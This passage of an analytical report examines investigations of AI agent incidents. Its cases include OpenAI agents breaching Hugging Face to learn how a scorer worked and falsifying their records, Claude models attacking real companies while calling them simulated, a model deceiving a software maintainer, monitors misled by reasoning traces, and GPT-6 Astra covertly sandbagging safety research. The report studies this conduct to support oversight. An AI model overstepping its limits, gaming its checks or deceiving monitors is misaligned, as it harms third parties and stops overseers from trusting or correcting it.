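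Letting METR in gave OpenAI's critics more to quote, and a developer who saw the reaction to the report might well have regretted allowing it. Within a week, Casar was using the report's findings against OpenAI, including the number of agents involved and their falsified records. He also cited limitations that METR had openly acknowledged, such as possible errors in its AI-assisted analysis, to argue that the inquiry had been inadequate.

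Yet neither company withdrew from outside review. After METR's early drafts pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them more. On 31 August, five days after the report on OpenAI appeared, Anthropic was still only planning its own review by METR, and it had signed the agreement by 9 September.

Both companies' incidents were already public, though, and refusing an investigation would have looked bad. The deterrent is probably stronger for a company that has found an incident nobody else knows about, because it can avoid a harsh report by saying nothing. Having investigators read the traces confidentially would not solve this, because the company fears the report's conclusions as well as quotations from the traces. Aviation rules restrict the release of cockpit recordings partly because of a similar worry about candour. The objection's weight for AI depends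 on whether developers can still keep their incidents secret.

### Keeping secrets outside the company

Investigators who read the traces could also leak their contents, deliberately or by accident. RBC-Ukraine reports that developers fear evaluators could pass secret technology to competitors. Measures under consideration include having company staff supervise evaluators and barring evaluators from working at several competing laboratories at once.

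Restricting an evaluator to one company would limit what it could learn. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the internal models of four rival companies, which an evaluator tied to one of them could not have had. Someone who has read only one company's traces may also find it hard to tell whether a worrying behavior is unique to that company's models.

METR limits what each of its own staff can see. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few staff may discuss. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes, and the software enforces this for transcripts. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.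 The policy also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as calendar entry titles on a meeting-room display or bets on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

METR says it also uses hardware-based logins and approved devices, monitors its systems for intrusion, tests and audits its security at least once a year, and gets continuing feedback from outside experts. It has also obtained a recognised security certification, SOC 2 Type I, which covers the design of such controls at a particular date.

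A small nonprofit that held complete transcripts from several leading developers would be an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, attackers stole a key for running public models. METR investigated with outside consultants and believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. The incidents don't show that METR is careless, and larger organisations have suffered worse.

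One option is never to let the traces leave the developer. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes giving auditors access to model weights in secure reading rooms, like those that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry use. Auditors would hand in their phones before entering a soundproofed room that guards inspect for hidden devices. The theft of its weights would harm a developer far more than the theft of some traces, so precautions good enough for weights would be more than enough for traces.

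OpenAI's arrangement was a much milder version of this, since METR worked with the transcripts at OpenAI's offices, but it still hindered the investigation. While writing about the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials, the investigators wanted to establish which other agent had given it the task. They had left the offices and could not check, so METR had to say it did not know for certain. They also could not repeat some of their earlier experiments on the full set of transcripts. A developer could avoid much of this by letting investigators return to the record while they write, which would protect its secrets just as well.

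## What the traces showed that other records did not

Outside access to raw traces is justified only if the traces add to the evidence that exists without them. The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of this because several groups reconstructed it from different records. Hugging Face worked mainly from logs, outside researchers worked from files the agents had left in public, and METR and Redwood Research worked from the agents' transcripts. The groups without transcripts got most of the events right. They had more trouble explaining why the agents attacked and had almost no evidence of whether the agents knew they weren't supposed to.

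### What outsiders could reconstruct

Hugging Face knew its attacker was an AI before OpenAI disclosed its role. On 20 July, the day before that disclosure, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the company's statement that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion through tens of thousands of automated actions.

The two companies then worked out whose agents these were, mostly from ordinary security records and without needing the agents' reasoning traces. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach, and had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal servers during its own investigation.

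Hugging Face published its full timeline on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 recovered actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Hugging Face had compared the agents' logs from the code sandbox with its own platform logs, so it could often tell both what an agent had ordered and what had happened as a result. Some of the material was encrypted. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines for the analysis, which kept the stolen credentials in-house.

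The timeline also showed what the agents took. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. Hugging Face inferred that "the agent" had been trying to steal the test's solutions instead of solving the problems itself.

That was a sensible inference, and the company was careful to present it as one. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for an intruder to open five datasets about hacking tests and ignore everything else. But a record of downloads can't show whether the agent wanted the answers or wanted to know how the test is marked.

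Activity fell by about half on 12 July and fell again on the 13th, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Based on the transcripts, METR attributes the drop to the agents' failure to find anything useful and to the sudden exit of many of them. Without the transcripts, the victim might have thought the attacker had found what it was looking for. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that an AI classifier had picked out as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks something outside the agents probably killed their runs, but it doesn't know what, and it didn't examine the ends of those transcripts.

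Other researchers worked from files the agents left behind. The agents had used public Hugging Face repositories to store their tools and pass on stolen data. A security firm retrieved 510 files from two of these repositories and described them in a sponsored article on SC Media. The files cover eight hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. They include code for the agents' tools, the output of some commands, and stolen files, so the firm could follow parts of the operation one command at a time.

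The firm read the code but didn't run it. A tool had evidently run if the files include its output. If they include only its code, the tool might have worked, failed or never been used.

The firm had more trouble working out the agents' purpose. It thought that the tools went far beyond what the agents would have needed to find the test's solutions, and that nothing in the files distinguished the tools from those of an attacker with much broader aims. It also found that the agents had changed a container image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run), but the firm couldn't tell why.

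The transcripts may explain the change that puzzled the firm. Some agents were trying to swap the programs they had to attack for easier versions, and one of the most active agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems might help supply those programs to the test. METR could not find out why some agents believed this. It also doesn't discuss that change, so this explanation is only a guess.

*Further public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong by researchers who found more of the agents' files, has similar difficulties. The researchers warn that their conclusions about the agents' motives and psychology are subjective. They could not tell whether there were two attackers or one attacker working in two phases. They also wondered whether the agents thought Hugging Face was a simulation, partly because the agents had openly labelled some of their scripts as attack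 tools.

The transcripts settle the first of these questions, since they show that hundreds of separate agents took part. They are less conclusive on the second. One agent, while considering whether to report what it had found, called it a "massive real HF security breach artifact". That agent seems to have known that the target was real, but METR does not say how many others did.

### From an impossible task to Hugging Face

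In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of the programs.

OpenAI instead counted the tasks that no model had ever solved in its internal testing, which came to 198 of 898, or 22%. This figure may be lower than the creators' estimate because OpenAI didn't check how agents obtained their flags, so an agent could have passed some impossible tasks by getting the flag another way. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

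This is strong evidence that unsolvable tasks drove agents to the board, and it doesn't depend on their reasoning traces. The traces are more useful for understanding how an agent got from a broken test question to another company's servers. The best-documented example is PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main message board. It had to use a flaw whose output the program discarded, so it couldn't get the flag that way.

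The table shows the agent's actions beside its reasoning, as METR reports them. In the last column, the words in quotation marks are the agent's own and the rest is paraphrase.

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did | What it wrote in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Explored OpenAI's internal package store and created test folders in it | The store might be "exploitable/info leak!" |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | Created a folder whose name was a request for ideas about its task | "Could communicate via cache names!" Other agents might have the same task or a related one |
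| 9 July, about 08:00 | Asked the board about Hugging Face credentials | A restricted dataset there contained another model's attempts at a similar test and might be useful |
| 9 July, about 09:00 | Sent its notes to PHASEONE[big], a new agent with the same task | The new agent had a large budget left and "can take over research" |

Someone with only the middle column would see an agent making odd folders and then looking for other people's login details. The last column makes it much clearer that the agent was stuck on its task and trying anything that might help, though that doesn't make the request for credentials more acceptable.

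METR believes that a request from the agent PHASEONE10841 started the search for credentials. METR's report doesn't show that agent taking part in the break-in, so Hugging Face's logs may contain no record of it. On 10 July another agent, 38148c, took up the search and found two working credentials. Early the next morning 38148c found a way to obtain files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours.

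OpenAI could trace the habit further back because it also had the training traces. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed for its task left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, a different agent needed the same file. It guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face, searched the site and tried a login token it had found exposed online.

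OpenAI then searched the reasoning traces from one of the training runs behind the main model. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, had risen sharply. No one could have learned this from Hugging Face's logs or the recovered files, and outsiders have only OpenAI's account of it.

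### Answers or information about the scorer

Besides the transcripts, METR and Redwood had a copy of the agents' message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR got that figure by using an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the transcripts for signs of participation. METR spot-checked this kind of work but could not check all of it.

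These totals are based mostly on what the agents did. The investigators needed the reasoning traces to learn why the agents did it, and they reached a different answer from Hugging Face's.

According to Redwood Research's summary of the investigation, the agents on the board had found a general way to cheat within four hours. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the right flag without breaking into anything. As METR understands it, an agent could have submitted that flag and received a perfect score.

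The agents still wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to notice. So the agents had the answers but thought they couldn't use them.

This makes stealing answers a weak explanation for the attack. The agents still lacked a way to fool the scorer, and they hoped that records of earlier test runs on Hugging Face would help them find one.

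METR also had an AI model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July. The model could assign each agent several motives, so the motive counts add up to far more than 100.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
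| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Taken alone, these numbers support Hugging Face's explanation fairly well, since 89 of the agents showed interest in solutions or other agents' runs. When limited to one main motive per agent, the model classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other runs. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and it thinks the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want to read another agent's run to find a solution or to learn how the scorer had treated that run.

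The exact percentages therefore matter less than the fact that the agents could already produce their flags. METR adds that many of the agents were very confident their tasks were impossible. If they were right, there was no legitimate solution to steal.

Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's most important coordinators, hoped to find the hidden logs of earlier agents that had attempted its task. It reasoned, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." The model tagged 44 agents for opportunistic exploration, and 66 sought infrastructure or credentials. Agents without a specific target had reason to search everywhere, which may help explain why the security firm found such a broad set of tools.

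OpenAI had the same traces and many more, yet its report, published the same day as METR's, describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions. OpenAI and METR both report that the models tried to trick the evaluator, and METR accepts that some agents were trying to get the solutions. But METR regards the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of the attempts to trick the evaluator, and OpenAI doesn't connect the two. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have missed this connection, even though OpenAI had read the traces.

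The disagreement matters for prevention. If the agents were after the answers, OpenAI could protect the answers better. That would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and are worried about the scorer, since they would still have a reason to break into any system that might reveal how the scorer works. Removing the impossible tasks would probably help in either case.

### What the agents knew

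Hugging Face's logs would look much the same if the agents had believed the company was a permitted target. The traces are strong evidence that many of the agents didn't believe this.

METR used AI classifiers to search 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate for all 700 attackers. In it, agents often remarked that their own or other agents' behaviour was unintended, and METR saw no agent decide that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

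*If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment from a mistake by what the system knew, and by that test this looks like misalignment. As with the travel agency's agent, a clearer rule would probably have helped little, because the agents quoted here already understood the limit.

A few agents held back. METR describes one that saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious activity and declined to take part at all. A second agent realised that a key it held would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It left the machines alone on ethical grounds but kept using its stolen Hugging Face credentials.

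Victims can't easily detect this kind of restraint. An agent that stays away leaves nothing in their logs, and a machine an agent decided not to delete looks like any other. To learn which agents behaved better, and whether a developer could train others to do the same, investigators need a record of what the agents decided as well as the damage they did.

The agents' scruples could be odd. One agent found that it had access to email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), so it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first one obeyed. The agent that objected to the email may itself have helped break into Hugging Face's servers. The first agent's reasoning names it as 38148C, which appears to be the agent that had found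 the stolen credentials and opened the way into those servers, though METR doesn't comment on this.

No agent told a human what was going on. METR had its AI classifier search all roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that had tried to alert someone or considered it. The classifier returned ten cases, but some were false positives, and only three to six agents had considered it. According to the AI's analysis, some thought reporting wasn't their task and some saw no easy way to do it. "We can notify? No user," wrote one. Others took the matter to the message board, which they seemed to regard as a reasonable authority.

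An action log could show that no agent raised the alarm, but not that a few had considered it. These cases suggest that a simple reporting channel might be worth providing. It might not help much, though, because the agents that mentioned the lack of a channel didn't look for one, and nearly all the others apparently never considered reporting.

The traces also help show whom the agents were hiding from. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface attack* reports that agents disguised stolen data and credentials, and suggests that they did so to get past automated systems. METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past such systems. At least 20% of the agents in its transcripts also showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and in the cases METR saw, they always said this was to fool the scorer.

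Reasoning about how to deceive people was rare and weak by comparison. In the strongest examples, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes to Hugging Face's code or data. Another agent chose one stolen token over others to request access to a dataset because the account behind it looked more established.

This is one of METR's more reassuring findings, but it depends heavily on AI classification. In one of those cases, the AI model analysing the transcript did not make clear that the agent's description of its change was deceptive. METR says its searches can't rule out stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

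### Orders, favours and second thoughts

The message board records who asked whom for what. For example, METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big], sometimes through other agents. But it is hard to tell why an agent obeyed an order or copied a practice without seeing its reasoning.

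In one small example, an agent created a mailbox on 9 July, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent did the same. METR believes the second agent had the idea independently because, in METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, it remarks that this isn't the existing convention and decides to introduce a new one. From the board alone, it would appear to have copied the first agent. A later agent examined someone else's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the practice, which then spread.

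The reasoning matters even more for understanding the agents that damaged their own chances. Learning about the scorer or trying out a way of cheating sometimes required an agent to risk failing its task, so the group recruited agents that were poisoned or had little budget left. One of these, KAM1196A, promised to take part in such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and that the results would help hundreds of others.

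KAM1196A was reluctant, and wrote in its reasoning "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but it decided that the information had "high value to many" and that it would honour the commitment. METR thinks it went ahead with the experiment but couldn't confirm this. In a log of its actions, the experiment would look like a blunder, because the agent would be disabling the program it needed to pass the test.

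Another agent, 49903, had proposed that agents leave behind scripts that would report on the scorer after their runs had ended. It prepared its own script, then deleted it minutes before submitting its work. Its reasoning was about its score. It estimated that the script had a better than 10% chance of spoiling its task and a less than 5% chance of helping, and wrote, "Keep simple." From the deletion alone, an observer might have concluded that the agent had second thoughts about cheating.

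It isn't clear how much of the cooperation was generosity. METR found that agents usually shared their discoveries freely, with no obvious benefit to themselves, and saw no sign of agents free-riding on others' work. Some described their help as altruistic. Yet only 21 of the 100 agents in the motive analysis mentioned helping their peers as a reason to join the attack. The others may have had another reason or cooperated out of habit.

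The way OpenAI trained the models gives some support to the explanation that the agents acted out of habit. One of its researchers told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but METR could not investigate this claim. OpenAI's report describes a tool through which its models learn to divide up work and exchange information. When OpenAI reviewed the traces from training, it found that agents had occasionally improvised communication channels when the tool was switched off, and that the training had then rewarded them for it.

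## Whether a trace tells why an agent acted

METR's conclusions about why agents attacked Hugging Face depend mainly on what the agents wrote, and a model can write a false account of its own reasons. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually led the model to act. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to explain its own incidents.

### The diagnosis that Anthropic withdrew

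In all four incidents the model's task, as in ExploitGym, was to retrieve a flag, this time from a fictional company's computer. Its instructions set no limits on where it could look. The runs went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software.
- The internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, attacked neighbouring machines that belonged to strangers, and got into one of them.
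- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account.
- The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but a misconfiguration stopped the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into a third party's machine.

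On 30 July, Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew about to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is much the same as scaffolding.) The models kept writing that the systems they reached were part of a simulation. If they believed that, they had no reason to think they were hurting anyone, and the main remedy was to seal the test environment properly. The internal research model, the newest of the three, had also stopped once it recognised its target was real. Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better.

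The same report gave grounds for doubt. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued itself back to the view that the internet was simulated. Among other things, it took the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them. Anthropic still called the models' belief arguably reasonable.

By 31 August Anthropic had a different preliminary view, but it had not yet established whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. In its full assessment of 9 September, Anthropic attributes the incidents to the open connection and to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic adds that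 it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

### Reading the trace and asking questions

Anthropic's main method in September was still to read the trace alongside the actions. In the Mythos 5 run, the model's reasoning described the results of its actions as part of the simulation 72% of the time and didn't address whether they were real 27% of the time. It clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. At action 81, for instance, the model wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

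An investigator can learn from a trace what explanation the model gave and when it wavered. What the model left out is harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 wrote openly that it had reached a real website with real users, but it hardly ever considered whether it had permission to attack them. The trace alone can't show whether the model assumed it had permission or didn't care.

Anthropic's researchers questioned the model by cutting off a transcript at some point, inserting a message from a human as if somebody had interrupted the run, and recording the answer. When they asked Opus 4.7 whether its target was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it said it had authorisation. When they then asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover them.

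Mythos 5 gave less consistent answers. At around action 70, shortly after it committed itself to the malicious package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in about 88% of its answers. That rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went live, even though evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating. The rate rose again late in the run, after the model's software had condensed its history into a summary for the second time.

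The answers also depended on the audience the researchers described. When they called a question a private note that the operators would not see, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted possible harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or reduce what it was doing. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

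At least some of these answers must be false, since they contradict each other, but it is hard to say which. In another experiment, Anthropic asked about real-world impact at almost the same stage of the run as the 88% peak, and only 10% of the answers acknowledged any. The wording of the question or its exact timing may account for the difference. An investigator who had tried only one version would have formed a very different impression depending on which one it was.

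Questioning an agent can also make it consider something for the first time. Suppose the travel agency's agent had used the hotel's staff login without first writing that this was probably not allowed. If an investigator asked whether it had permission, it might well say no, but that would only show that it could work out the answer when asked. This is a reason to be careful with the 88% figure, which Anthropic takes to suggest that Mythos 5 knowingly did something that might be harmful.

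### Showing the evidence without its context

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed the result of each action in the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. This makes it hard to attribute the mistake to a lack of ability, and suggests that something earlier in the run had affected how the model interpreted what it saw.

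The gap between 79% and 1% probably makes the bias look larger than it was. The copies had to answer the question, while the original model was working on its task and could ignore the question. The copies also lacked the original's context, in which Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access. Being told this would change how a model interpreted the same evidence, which is not necessarily bias.

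The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, because it had investigated whether its internet was real, using roughly 50,000 tokens and running tests. It classified 31% of the evidence as a sign of the real internet, 38% as a sign of a simulation and most of the rest as ambiguous. Copies that saw the same items separately classified 66% as signs of the real internet. When Anthropic had the model repeat this stage, it concluded that the internet was simulated in 75% of the replays, so the original error was not a chance result. When the researchers later suggested that it had been biased, it agreed at least partly in every answer, and in 28% of them it reversed its conclusion and said the environment was real.

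### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Anthropic used resampling to test what would have changed the model's behaviour, which none of these methods shows. In the travel agency's case, an investigator could return to the moment before the agent used the login, delete the remark that the clerk needed the rates that day, and run the model from there many times. The deadline probably mattered if the agent then did not use the login, but it was probably not the reason if the agent used the login just as often, whatever the agent had written about it.

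Anthropic made edits of this kind to all three of the transcripts it studied in depth:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | Hints that the internet was real, or hints that it was fake | Continued in about 45% of reruns in either case, much as with no change |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to upload in 22% |
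| Mythos 5 | A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task | Stopped in 90% if the reminder came immediately before, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Internal research model, where it had originally stopped | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | Never stopped |
| Internal research model | A sentence in its own reasoning asserting that the situation was real | Always stopped |
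| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted in about 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | Acted in about 23%, mostly just reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted |

The Mythos 5 result was the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. Hints that the internet was real, given just before the model committed itself, raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its behaviour hardly changed. In one rerun it wrote that the package index looked real, or else like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". If the model had found the attack acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it hesitate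 more often. But it did mostly stand down once the evidence was unambiguous, so the belief cannot have been entirely irrelevant.

Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. It had already acknowledged in its trace that the company was real, so more proof made no difference, but clearer information about permission did. In this case the trace was a reasonably good guide to what the model believed. It thought the exercise somehow covered the company, and it mostly stopped when it learned otherwise.

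Anthropic had to correct a conclusion it had drawn from an action after the reruns of the internal research model. The model had stopped, which in July looked like the most encouraging fact in the report, but in reruns from the same point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether it would have stopped eventually. If the chance of stopping was an independent 5.5% in every ten actions, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred, but if its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. In a separate test, Anthropic added a way to abandon the task without penalty, and the model took it every time it was available soon after the target had disappeared.

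When Anthropic inserted a sentence into this model's reasoning, the model stopped in all of the reruns or in none, depending on whether the sentence called the environment real or simulated. So what a model writes in its trace can affect what it does next, as well as describe decisions it has already made.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. Another model usually has to invent the results of the agent's new actions, and these results may be unconvincing. The agent also starts partway through a run in which it has already misbehaved, and it tends to continue in the same way. This tendency can be strong, as three turns of the agent's own work were enough to more than halve the effect of the scope reminder.

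### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's last method examines the model's activations rather than its words. Activations are large sets of numbers that a model produces as it processes text, and they encode the information it is working with. Anthropic used one tool that turns activations into short written descriptions and another that measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word.

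Both tools found faint signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. Its reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, but at 44 of them (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The second tool found signals for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation, against 8.2% in comparable text, although the model had written nothing hesitant.

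Anthropic rightly calls these results inconclusive. The first tool can produce false descriptions. In some answers to follow-up questions, the model was arguing that its situation was simulated. The tool described these answers with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing", which sounds damning but may simply describe the text.

Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the trace and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising after the mistake in July. The other methods don't rely on the model's honesty, but they leave more room for interpretation. Nearly all the percentages come from AI graders, whose work Anthropic could only partly check. It is most confident in comparisons, such as reruns with and without an edit, because a grader's errors should affect both sides similarly.

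### A second investigation of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute ran similar experiments on the incident in its own testing, in which Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software maintainer's repository and invented several people to press for the code's approval. The institute was not a disinterested investigator, because it had run the test that went wrong. But it is outside Anthropic, and it had the unredacted transcripts and could run the model.

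In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model carries forward when its history becomes too long. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample they observed. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

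The researchers also listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A merely careless model would presumably have made some mistakes in the other direction, so the one-sided pattern is good evidence of bias.

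They tested other models in the same situation. In the runs where a model attacked, it had reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. In the remaining runs, an investigator would find no explicit reasoning about harm to interpret. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a parallel experiment by Anthropic on the same incident. When the transcript was replayed from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

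The institute acknowledges in its limitations that it relied heavily on traces and on answers to questions, and that it is unclear how to verify either. It adds that reading the traces was crucial to understanding the incident at all.

### New scenarios

Both organisations also built new simulated exercises to test whether the behaviour was limited to a few runs. Anthropic's version could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

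Whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm in these runs, it wrote in its trace that at least part of the situation was fake. In about three quarters of the cases, it called the whole environment fake. In the others, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but wrote that the people were bots or actors. The newer models also did severe harm only after writing that they were in a simulation. This is hard to interpret because they were in one. The models may have been biased, or they may have noticed flaws in a test built by an automated auditor.

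The institute's 100 scenarios produced much lower figures for the newer models than Anthropic's tests did, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harmful action. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer models also suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment, and the institute can't tell whether they have better intentions or are better at recognising tests. Both sets of results support the claim that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but the exact rates for the newer models are much less informative.

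### The monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also gave the incident transcripts to a monitor, an AI model that looks for sabotage and very reckless behaviour in records of past runs. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5's claims in its reasoning that everything was simulated had led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless.

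A test of a different developer's models gave a similar result. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) ("AI writes false justifications for its own answers") reports that the UK AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra check records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop in detection or state how many records the comparison covered. Models from the same family may share blind spots, and one might be especially likely to accept another's excuses.

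The reasoning can still be useful to monitors. OpenAI concluded in late 2025 that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Anthropic's monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm it was doing and written about it. An investigator could reasonably form a view of the actions before reading the agent's explanation. Investigators who use AI to search transcripts, as METR did at OpenAI, could run each search with and without the reasoning and look closely at the cases where the results differ.

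### Other evidence on faithfulness

Doubts about faithfulness are older than these incidents. In an April 2025 experiment described by Exame, Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that this measure is too strict, because a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

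These were short questions, which a model can often answer with little reasoning. An agent on a long task has to write down its steps, but it may not need to write down its reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes what steps a model took from why it behaved as it did. The traces from the Hugging Face attack are probably more reliable about the steps than about the reasons. If an agent wrote that it would look for a login token and then looked for one, the log confirms the plan but not the reason the agent gave for it.

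OpenAI has since found a model whose reasons were missing from most of the relevant traces. GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research than on comparable tasks, for example by abandoning working solutions or reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In a coding test, it completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when OpenAI framed the task as safety research and about 16% when a matching task was framed as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. One OpenAI researcher suggests that the model finds such tasks dubious but avoids refusing them openly. OpenAI established the difference by running the model on matched tasks, and someone with only the traces could easily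 have missed it.

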